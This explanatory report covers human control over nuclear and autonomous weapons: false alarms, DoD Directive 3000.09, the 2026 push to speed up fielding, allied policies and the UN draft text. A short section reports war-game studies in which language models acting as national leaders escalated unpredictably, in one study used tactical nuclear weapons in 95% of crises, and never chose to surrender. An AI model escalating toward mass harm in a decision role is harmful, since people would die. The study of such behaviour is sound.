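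This much is well supported, although the account of what Petrov thought is his own. The computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, but Petrov withheld his confirmation. At least three higher command centres would have assessed the warning before the political leadership faced a decision. Petrov had no means of launching anything, so some popular versions are wrong to say that he refused to press a launch button or kept the alarm from his superiors.

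It is harder to say whether Petrov prevented a war. Soviet plans at the time relied mainly on absorbing an attack and retaliating afterwards, so an alarm from satellites alone would probably not have led to a launch. But Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, thought leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated if told an attack was under way. Petrov couldn't know which would happen, and he made the right decision on poor evidence.

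### Why waiting is affordable

A warship may save itself by firing at an incoming missile, but a country that launches its nuclear missiles on warning does not stop the ones already coming, so it loses the same cities whether or not it launches. The added loss from missing a real attack is therefore mainly the missiles, bombers and leaders destroyed before they can retaliate. Submarines hidden at sea make this loss much less serious because they can still retaliate days later.

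A mistaken launch starts the war that the weapons are meant to deter, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. Launching should therefore require near certainty that the attack is real. Starting a bomber's engines can require less, because the crew can switch them off again.

False alarms are also far more common than attacks. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that its equipment might send out false information two or three times a year. If the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000, about one such warning in 2,500 would be real. If working sensors that would detect a real attack 99% of the time show nothing, the chance that the warning is real falls to about one in 250,000. The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, and the chance of attack would be much higher in a crisis, when officers would also be more inclined to believe a warning.

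### Launch under attack and Perimeter

In the late 1970s, US war plans gained an option to launch land-based missiles while enemy warheads were still in flight. The argument for it is that silos are fixed targets at known locations. An enemy who thought he could destroy them, along with the president and the command posts, might be tempted to strike first. The option reduces that temptation, so on this view a policy of always waiting makes an attack more likely. Hart and Goldwater made the related point that submarine missiles could destroy many of the sensors and command posts, which made the minutes before they landed very valuable.

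The National Security Archive quotes Odom's objection in 1979 that electronic warnings were "just not good enough" to establish that an attack on the US silos had begun. He also objected that the US missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. His first objection is stronger, because launching on warning deters an enemy only if the president is prepared to rely on warnings like those of November 1979.

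The Soviet Union worried even more about losing its leaders in a first strike, and in the 1980s it developed a system called Perimeter. Under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the political and military leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos. The National Security Archive calls the system semi-automatic and notes that it may have reduced human safeguards to a minimum. Blair was uneasy about so much automation with so few people in control.

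Perimeter could also make a false alarm less dangerous. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he is dead has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, and a faulty chip is less likely to produce false signs of an explosion on the ground than a false number on a screen. But the officers in the bunker would have to decide with little outside information, and there might be nobody left to order them to stop. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system still existed. To deal with the same problem, each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed.

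### Commitments to human control

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made a similar promise that year in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The act sets no penalty, but it is harder to reverse than a posture review, which a new administration can replace.

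On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and provides for no inspections. It is also narrower than the 2022 promise, because it covers only the decision and not the information behind it. Russia has made no equally explicit pledge about AI. Its 2024 nuclear doctrine reserves the decision for the president, but also allows nuclear use on reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia, before any have landed.

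The reliability of the information matters as much as who makes the decision. Podvig quotes Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, who wanted AI kept out of decisions about "how and when a nuclear weapon is used", and replies that people already make such decisions on information that computers have processed. In June 1980 people made every decision, yet false warnings from a faulty chip led bomber crews to start their engines twice in four days. Officers could see that the numbers were absurd, but they would have found the same data harder to doubt if software had turned it into a plausible written assessment. A call to NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion.

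### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested how language models behave as national leaders by having five models each run eight imaginary countries over 14 turns. All five showed some escalation, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

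In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 simulated crises between nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the crises. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. No model ever chose to surrender or to give the other side what it wanted.

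These results are a good reason not to let such models decide on nuclear use, but they provide little evidence about how likely a real war would be. The models faced no real consequences, and the designers chose the crises and the list of possible moves. No humans played under the same rules, so it is unclear whether people would have escalated less. The games also left out the separate sensors, authentication codes and crews who might hesitate in real command systems.

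The games also tested how far a model would escalate in a crisis, whereas the officers of 1979, 1980 and 1983 had to decide whether an attack was happening. Researchers could come closer to the officers' task by giving a model SAC's display from 3 June 1980 and the satellite and radar data, which showed no missiles, and counting how often the model reported an attack. They could then vary the number of missiles on the display and the political tension, and give officers the same data for comparison.

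## The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the main US rule on autonomy in non-nuclear weapons. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks reissued it in January 2023 when she held the same post. It sets conditions for designing, testing and using autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and names the officials who must approve some of these weapons, but it bans no type of weapon. US policy requires positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but the directive contains no equivalent requirement for the weapons it covers.

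The directive is internal policy, not a statute, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026. That year the department also told its officials to treat delay as a danger in itself.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each engagement, although people often say that US policy does require such approval. An operator must select a semi-autonomous weapon's targets only because the directive defines the category that way. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous, and the department may still field it, usually after more senior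 officials have approved it.

The required human judgment can come well before the weapon fires. When officials review an autonomous weapon before development, they check that its design allows for human judgment in planning and use. A commander might therefore exercise that judgment in the morning, by choosing an area, a time limit and a type of target, and have no part in an engagement that afternoon.

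Outsiders do not know how often the department has approved such a weapon. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive to particular systems. Just Security reads current policy as authorising no offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and in mid-2026 it knew of no reports to the contrary. It adds that the department has never directly denied using them, and that Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce a weapon of this kind.

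### When a weapon must stop or ask

The directive's nearest equivalent to a duty to halt applies to the weapon itself. A weapon must complete an engagement within limits, including those on time and area, that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

If the radio link is down when a weapon reaches its time or area limits, it cannot get further input from its operator, so it has to stop. A drone needs only a clock and its own position to do this, not an understanding of the battle. The rule therefore works well for a drone with 30 minutes to search a small area. But the limits are whatever the commander intended, and the directive sets no maximum. Suppose a drone has orders to search a city for nine hours, and a school bus parks beside the target in the second hour. The law of war would require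 a halt, but this clause would not, because the drone would still be within its limits.

Operators must also have clear procedures to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions, and "transparent feedback on system status". The Patriot director who ordered launchers to ready in 2003, apparently unaware that his batteries were in automatic mode, needed such feedback. It would have helped the captain of the Vincennes less, because he knew what his weapons were doing but was wrong about the aircraft. The requirement covers the state of the weapon, but a decision to halt usually depends on information about the target.

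Switching off a function is different from recalling a missile already in flight. The directive goes furthest towards a real halt for weapons that use AI, because the department's ethical principles for AI then apply as well. One of them requires the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. That principle doesn't specify whether a person or the system itself should notice the behaviour, or how quickly.

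### Testing and senior approval

Before the department fields an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, testers must test it under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. They must test it again after software changes to check that critical safety features still work. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as expected, but does not quantify it.

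If a weapon errs in 1% of engagements, its chance of completing 300 test engagements without an error is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer who wants to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% therefore needs about 300 tests without an error, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. These figures assume that test conditions resemble those in combat. A supplier that changes the targeting software every month would in principle have to repeat the tests every month, unless engineers could show that the change did not affect the relevant behaviour.

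Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check the weapon's limits, its controls, the training of its operators and its legal review. A weapon must go through the process again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from those of the approved version.

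The directive makes it fairly clear who answers for putting a weapon into service. It helps less after a mistaken strike, because an operator can still select the wrong target for a weapon that has passed every test. At Kunduz, people chose the target, and a semi-autonomous missile that flew accurately to the hospital would still have met the directive's definition.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

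The two versions share most of their wording, but several of the differences affect who can stop a weapon or who must review it first. The left-hand version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose communications | Must not select and engage new targets by themselves | No separate rule |
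| Supervised defence that needs no senior review | Protects crewed bases and platforms, and may not select people as targets | Also protects uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and may select only materiel (equipment) as targets |
| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | Has no stated exception |

The 2023 directive omits the 2012 rule on lost communications, but a drone programmed to choose new targets after losing its link requires senior review. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from that review only if it has no mode in which its designers intend it to work autonomously, and this drone has such a mode. Under the 2012 version, the drone would have broken a design requirement. It now counts as an autonomous weapon that needs approval, though the practical result may often be the same. The 2012 version stated in one sentence which lost-link behaviour engineers had to rule out,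 but since 2023 they have had to work it out from the definitions.

The exemption for supervised defence makes sense for guns like the Phalanx, whose crews cannot approve every shot in a mass attack. But it covers materiel targets, which presumably include aircraft with people in them. A new system that worked like Patriot in automatic mode would therefore seem to qualify, even though Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The department would still have to test the system and train its crews, but the three senior officials would not have to review it. A short decision time is a good reason to let such a weapon fire by itself, but also a reason to scrutinise it more beforehand, because its operators will have little chance to correct it.

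Any one of four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The 2012 version expressly excluded the legal review from the waiver. The newer version drops that sentence, but it separately requires the services to legally review every weapon they buy or modify, and the waiver does not cover that requirement. A lawyer must therefore still examine the weapon, though the three senior officials may not check that this happened. The directive does not define urgency or specify how long a waiver lasts.

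### The scattered tanks

Just Security describes a drone swarm that is a good test of these definitions. Its commander selected a particular formation of enemy tanks, but the tanks scattered before the swarm arrived. The question is whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one.

A lawyer in favour could argue that the commander selected those tanks, and that a tank that drives into a wood is still part of the group. The directive defines a specific target group as a "discrete group of potential targets" and has no rule about how close together its members must stay. A lawyer against could reply that the same definition excludes a general class of targets, such as a particular model of tank. Once the formation has broken up, a drone searching for that model is attacking a class, because it cannot distinguish a tank that belonged to the formation from one that has just arrived with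 another unit.

Whether the swarm is semi-autonomous depends largely on how the drones recognise their targets. If a surveillance aircraft has followed every tank since the formation was intact, the tanks are still the targets the commander selected, and the swarm is semi-autonomous on either argument. If the drones lost sight of the tanks and will attack anything of the right shape, they are selecting targets themselves and the swarm is an autonomous weapon. The drones might also look for the right shape only within the distance the tanks could have driven. The directive leaves open whether that is close enough to the commander's original choice.

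An enemy tank is normally a lawful target whichever unit it belongs to, so hitting the wrong tank would not in itself break the law of war. The greater worry is that the drones will mistake other things for tanks. If ten tanks scatter at 20 km/h, they may be anywhere within 5 km after 15 minutes, an area of about 79 square kilometres, and anywhere within 10 km after 30 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If there is one vehicle per 20 square kilometres that the software would mistake for a tank, the swarm will meet about four of them in the smaller area and 16 in the larger. If the swarm found and attacked everything resembling a tank, about 28% of its attacks would be wrong after 15 minutes and 61% after 30.

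The commander could restrict the drones to within 2 km of the formation's original position. After 15 minutes that area would contain, on average, fewer than one lookalike but also fewer than two of the ten tanks, if they had spread out evenly. Most of the tanks would escape. (The speed and the number of lookalikes are assumptions.)

With a working link, the drones can send back pictures and an operator can select each tank separately, which removes the problem of definition. Without one, the duty to stop or ask helps only if the commander set a limit that the drones have reached. An order to attack the formation within ten minutes and 2 km sets limits that the drones can check, while an order to "destroy the formation" leaves programmers to guess what the commander would have wanted.

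The classification also affects who is to blame. The directive makes combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a field such as special operations, responsible for preventing anyone from using a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval. If the hunt made a semi-autonomous swarm autonomous, the regional commander would have to explain why nobody stopped it or sought approval. Otherwise, the hunt would need no further approval, and investigators would have no breach of this duty to pursue.

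### Planning software and cyber tools

The directive applies only to weapon systems, and it excludes unarmed platforms and all autonomous cyber capabilities. This scope made sense when the weapon was the part most likely to select a target by itself, but it fits less well when a system earlier in the decision chain selects the target.

A planning program might rank 80 buildings from surveillance data, and an officer might approve the whole list in 20 minutes, or 15 seconds per building. Missiles would then fly to the coordinates. The missiles would be at most semi-autonomous, because a person selected the buildings. The program would have done most of the selecting, but it is not a weapon. Everyone involved could therefore comply with the directive while exercising very little judgment.

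If engineers built the same program into a missile launcher, the directive would probably cover it, because the directive lists cueing and prioritising targets among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons. It would be strange if the required care depended on which computer ran the program. According to Just Security, the problem will probably grow as weapons become parts of a larger network, and the department should clarify where such uses of AI belong.

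The exclusion of cyber tools gives a similarly odd result. The directive covers an automatic jammer that blinds an enemy radar with radio noise, but not a program that disables the same radar with malicious code. The jammer needs no senior review if it causes no physical damage. Other rules cover cyber operations, and the law of war may apply to their effects. But a self-spreading program can easily reach computers that nobody selected, so it seems a natural candidate for a requirement to stop or seek operator input.

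### The case for and against a flexible standard

US governments have left "appropriate" undefined on purpose. According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the right level of human judgment varies with the environment in which a weapon operates. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US delegation added that this level can vary even between functions of the same weapon.

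The delegation also defended the word "judgment" against the rival term "control". An operator who controls every step of a weapon's work may still approve each recommended strike by reflex, exercising hardly any judgment. The officer with 15 seconds per building is in much the same position. This is a strong argument against relying on a human veto alone, but it does not show that control is unnecessary, because even excellent judgment is of no use to someone who cannot stop the weapon.

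Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 rewrite, points to weapons that armed forces already accept, such as the radar-homing missile. A rule requiring a person's consent at the final moment would forbid that missile and the automatic modes that protect ships. Supporters of a fixed rule can answer that a rule may have exceptions, and the directive already lists some.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against weapons that operate without meaningful human control, has criticised both versions of the directive. It considers "appropriate" judgment too vague a standard, and objects that the department can change or waive its own policy. A treaty would be harder to set aside, but it would have to define "meaningful" control, and negotiators have found that no easier than the Pentagon has found defining "appropriate" judgment.

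The flexible standard would be easier to trust if outsiders could see how officials apply it. Courts often turn vague standards such as "reasonable" into usable rules by publishing decisions that later courts can follow. The Pentagon's reviewers seldom publish anything comparable. The department could disclose a few anonymised cases, including one like the scattered tanks, without revealing much about any weapon.

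### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, President Trump gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year after that. The update must support the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also be consistent with the memorandum's wider policy of speeding up adoption and removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

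The order keeps some safeguards. It requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it keeps commanders accountable for using AI lawfully. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action, which covers both the information and the technical means needed for a halt. It also bars suppliers from being able to disable AI that the military depends on. Whether these requirements slow anything down depends on what officials decide is an unnecessary barrier. The timetable was also awkward, because the new directive was due by 3 September but standard methods for testing national security AI were not due until 3 October.

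Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, objected in a letter to Hegseth a week after the order. He doubted that the department could analyse the risks properly in 90 days, and warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Host countries might then withdraw US access to bases or airspace, and an enemy who understood this could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. By his argument, one wrong engagement on an ally's territory could not only kill people but also make it harder for US forces to meet later threats.

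Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. One was about protection against friendly fire and covered targets recommended by decision-support systems as well as those chosen by weapons. Including those systems would take the discussion beyond the directive's present scope. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body working on such weapons, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

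News coverage up to early December 2026, three months after the deadline, mentions no new version of the directive. The department may have completed one without announcing it. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the department to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, but the notice need not be public. The 2023 version is the latest one available to the public.

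Congress has mostly asked for information about these weapons and left their design to the department. The following year's act requires periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. In its report on the bill for the same year, the Senate Armed Services Committee told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to review how the department carries out its guidance on responsible AI. Such provisions help lawmakers find out about a problem but don't give anyone the authority to stop a weapon.

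### Delay as an operational risk

In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". On 28 September he signed a memorandum on defences against drones that made a similar view part of office procedure.

According to a summary of the memorandum by ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. Every approval step needs a responsible owner and a deadline. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone office. If an official doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary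 information, and the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The correction removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to help coordinate reviews before fielding. Completed legal reviews now go through the legal adviser of the task force responsible for getting counter-drone systems into use, though the department's general counsel still receives them. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change.

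Delay can also do harm, and a sensible approval process should weigh that harm against the benefit of more testing. Suppose that 60 more days of testing would cut the chance of a mistake that kills 100 people from 5% to 1%. The tests would then save an expected four lives. They are worthwhile if the base can expect to lose fewer than four people to drones in those 60 days for lack of the system, but not if it can expect to lose more.

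The memorandum may bias officials toward approval by treating wrong approvals and wrong refusals differently. A refusal leaves a signed record under the heading "risk of inaction", and the published accounts mention no matching record for approvals. An official who thinks the evidence is evenly balanced will find it easier to approve. After the Stark and the Vincennes, naval captains had a similar incentive to prefer a wrong engagement to a missed threat. Requiring a signed explanation for risky approvals as well would largely fix the problem.

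The memorandum's scope limits the damage it could do, because it concerns permission to buy, connect and field equipment, and the department stated that the existing rules on operational use still applied. A crew that receives a drone-jamming gun sooner therefore gains no new authority to fire it. Officials may grant interim approval only where tests indicate low or manageable risk. Many counter-drone weapons would qualify for the directive's exemption for supervised defence even without the memorandum, so the ordinary safety and legal reviews matter more for them than for an offensive drone.

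### Project Agincourt and the new command

On 30 September, two days after signing the memorandum, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply drones and robots across the US military. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes him complaining that war is changing faster than "the process to support it". The United States has 11 combatant commands and last created one in 2019.

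A team called Project Agincourt, led by Owen West, is preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable that West and his deputy issued on 30 November. They planned to consult Congress about new purchasing powers by 31 December and to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Creating it requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

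The command's approved mission is to build uncrewed systems rapidly, at scale and at low cost, which the directive does not prevent. But the directive makes the military services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command responsible for testing weapons, training operators and submitting weapons for senior review. The new command, with what Hegseth calls "service-like authorities", would do much of the same work without being on that list. The rewritten directive could fix this by adding the command to the list. Otherwise, after an accident with one of the command's drones, the command and the service that used the drone could each argue that the other should have tested it.

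### The GAO review

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, offers some evidence of how well the department supervises the AI it already has. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February. Since 2020 it has adopted ethical principles, then six broader tenets for "responsible AI", then a plan with 64 efforts to carry them out. Its January 2026 strategy emphasized speed.

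Three of the ten officials in the auditors' survey did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment, and according to KJZZ four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Even if the auditors had picked the ten projects at random, the true share behind the three-in-ten result could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The answers do suggest that a project can get well under way before anyone settles who will monitor it.

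Uncertainty on this point would conflict with the directive if the system were a weapon. The service that owns an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must provide for monitoring, and senior reviewers must verify that a monitoring system is in place before they approve fielding. Software that only finds or ranks targets may fall outside the directive, leaving only the tenets to cover it. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not a department instruction. A target-finding tool can therefore supply targets to a closely regulated weapon while only advisory guidance covers monitoring of the tool itself.

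The office that promotes the tenets has few staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April. A council meant to help parts of the department solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four of those parts told the auditors that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the gap.

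Several of these lapses are delays. If officials had to record a missing monitoring plan or an unfilled safety post as they record a late approval for a counter-drone system, Hegseth's office would hear about those lapses too. The auditors recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed, but by 22 October it had not made the changes, and officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the office's reorganisation.

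## What other militaries and the UN talks require

The US directive allows a weapon to select its own targets if commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate" judgment over its use. Britain, NATO, Australia and China each use a different phrase, but none requires a person to approve every target. They differ more over whether somebody must be able to switch the weapon off.

| | Must a person approve each target? | Must a person supervise? | Can limits set beforehand be enough? | Must the weapon have a means of deactivation? |
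|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No | Depends on the context | Yes, in some contexts | Not under its own main phrase, but it has accepted NATO's wording |
| NATO | No | "Appropriate" interaction | Not settled | Yes, or a similar safeguard against unintended behaviour |
| Australia | No | Depends on the context | Yes, as part of a wider system | Only through a non-binding international declaration |
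| China | No | The weapon must stay under human control | Apparently not | Yes, for weapons it calls acceptable |

China's answers come from a paper its diplomats wrote for UN talks. The paper describes a negotiating position, and outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese units follow it.

### Britain's "context-appropriate" involvement

The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits in advance. The ministry's example was a warship under attack by hypersonic missiles, whose defences may have to fire faster than a person can react. A missile flying at 1,700 metres per second, about five times the speed of sound, covers 40 km in 24 seconds, less than half the 55 seconds that the crew in the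 earlier worked example needed to veto a shot.

In November 2024 the ministry followed this with a detailed instruction on dependable AI, JSP 936. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, gives the instruction's standard as "appropriate human oversight". The instruction also requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, so there should be somebody to question after a failure. But an engineer could not tell from either British phrase whether a drone needs an off switch.

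In late May 2026, the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that defence ministers were re-examining the principle that people should always choose targets. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to remove the human "when required" because its adversaries would not care about having one. He said some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them, and insisted that his views were consistent with government policy.

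Carns was right about the wording of the 2022 policy, which never promised that a person would choose each target. The ministry's 2024 statement to the UN leaves just as much room for weapons to choose their own. According to the Financial Times, the ministry said in it that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, but defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. A missile that searches for its own targets within an area set by an officer is therefore not "fully autonomous" if the ministry considers that limit appropriate. Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that removing people from targeting decisions could still put significant pressure on the law governing responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians.

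The government's Defence Investment Plan followed on 30 June. According to MiGFlug's *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), an article on an aviation website, at least some future weapons under the plan will make targeting decisions without a person authorising each strike. If so, the ministry has stated openly what its policy already allowed. The supervision of these projects may be changing more than the rule, and this matters because the strictness of a context-dependent standard depends on who judges the context. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, by Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against armed drones, reports that a new £100 million taskforce for military AI has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls, and that the ministry has replaced its AI ethics panel with an "expert advisory group".

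### NATO and Australia

NATO members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021. Under the governability principle, an AI system must allow appropriate interaction with people, and its users must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences. They must also be able to take steps, such as disengaging or deactivating the system, when it behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI contain nearly the same wording.

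This NATO principle is the closest that Britain and its allies come to requiring an off switch, but it addresses malfunctions better than mistakes. The Patriot that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 classified the aircraft by the criteria its designers had set, and the gunship at Kunduz fired where its crew aimed. In both cases, an officer watching the machine for "unintended behaviour" might not have seen any. NATO itself owns few weapons, so its members have to apply the principle through their own national rules.

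Australia, which is not a NATO member, told the UN talks in 2019 that its approach was a "system of control". The system covers a weapon's design, legal review and testing, then training, rules of engagement, the planning of an attack and an evaluation afterwards. No layer requires a person to approve the target. This is a realistic account of how large armed forces work, and it is similar to Jensen's argument about the F-16 pilot who bombs a target that others have checked. But most of these layers are complete before the weapon is launched, so they give little help to an officer who learns something new ten minutes later.

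Australian officers may also have to work under several standards at once. The Cove sets out three wordings used by Australia's coalition partners, including the American "judgment" and the British "oversight". It then offers five draft procedures for individual units, because formal doctrine had not yet provided any. In a coalition strike, one country's software might propose a target that another country's aircraft attacks. Agreement on who may call a halt, and in what order, would matter more to the crews than which term each country uses.

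### China's narrow category

In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. It listed five characteristics of the unacceptable kind:

- the weapon carries enough of a payload to kill;
- no human intervenes in or controls any part of its mission;
- nobody can terminate it once it has started;
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets;
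- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

On the natural reading, a weapon must have all five characteristics to belong to the category. Very few weapons would have all five, and probably no general would want one that did. A swarm that chose its own targets over a city would fall outside the category if it had a working stop command, even if its operators never had time to use it. Without a stop command, it would still fall outside if its software stayed fixed during the mission. The law of war already forbids weapons with the fourth characteristic, so a ban on the whole category would add very little.

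China's description of acceptable weapons is much stricter. They may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and their use must comply with the law of war. Taken literally, the suspension requirement is stronger than any halt requirement in the British or US rules, and many existing missiles would fail it because nobody can recall them. These missiles are not "unacceptable" either, since they do not learn or kill indiscriminately. The paper leaves a large class of weapons between its two definitions, including most of those that governments are arguing about.

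### Two sets of voluntary promises

The US State Department launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Britain and Australia but not China or Russia. The final text omits an early version's commitment to human control over decisions on nuclear weapons.

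States that endorse the declaration agree to put safeguards in place against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The wording has the same weakness as NATO's, but the declaration has a better scope than the US directive because it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. It is not legally binding and provides for no inspections or penalties.

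A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries taking part endorsed the final principles. These affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, testing and the exchange of information about national oversight. Neither the United States nor China endorsed them. The US had already promised nearly everything in the principles in 2023, so it probably declined more because it had become less keen on such agreements than because it objected to a particular safeguard.

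### The UN draft text

The UN talks in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts drafted "elements" that a future agreement might contain, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding.

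The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (version of 18 December 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if an operator has set the target's parameters, or if its user intends only to damage equipment.

Hours before the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that whether the revised definition covers a system depends on what the system can do, not its purpose or primary function, according to the United Nations transcript. Anduril's Altius drone would therefore probably be covered if it can complete a mission alone, even though the company says an operator makes the final decision.

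The chair also interpreted a "specific group of targets" as a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that picks its own targets from within a category is still autonomous. The US directive draws a similar distinction, and neither settles how to classify a swarm that searches only the area its scattered targets could have reached.

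The December draft would prohibit using weapons that can never comply with the law of war (for instance, because they are inherently indiscriminate), using a weapon when its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires, and directing a weapon at civilians. Only the second prohibition adds much to what existing law clearly prohibits. It makes unpredictability a reason not to launch, so a commander could violate it even if no civilians were hit.

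For weapons that remain lawful, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to achieve it. States should limit the types of targets a weapon can engage by itself, as well as the duration, area and number of those engagements. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, including by learning during operation. It should stay within a defined perimeter and attack only military objects.

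The US directive's list of examples does not include a limit on the number of engagements. Unlike the measures listed, such a limit caps the number of wrong attacks. In the earlier example of the scattered tanks, about 16 of the swarm's 26 attacks after 30 minutes would have been wrong. A limit of five engagements would leave that proportion unchanged but reduce the expected number of wrong attacks to three and the number of tanks destroyed from ten to two. A commander who expects few real targets could accept this limit with little loss, but it would severely restrict one who faces an armoured division.

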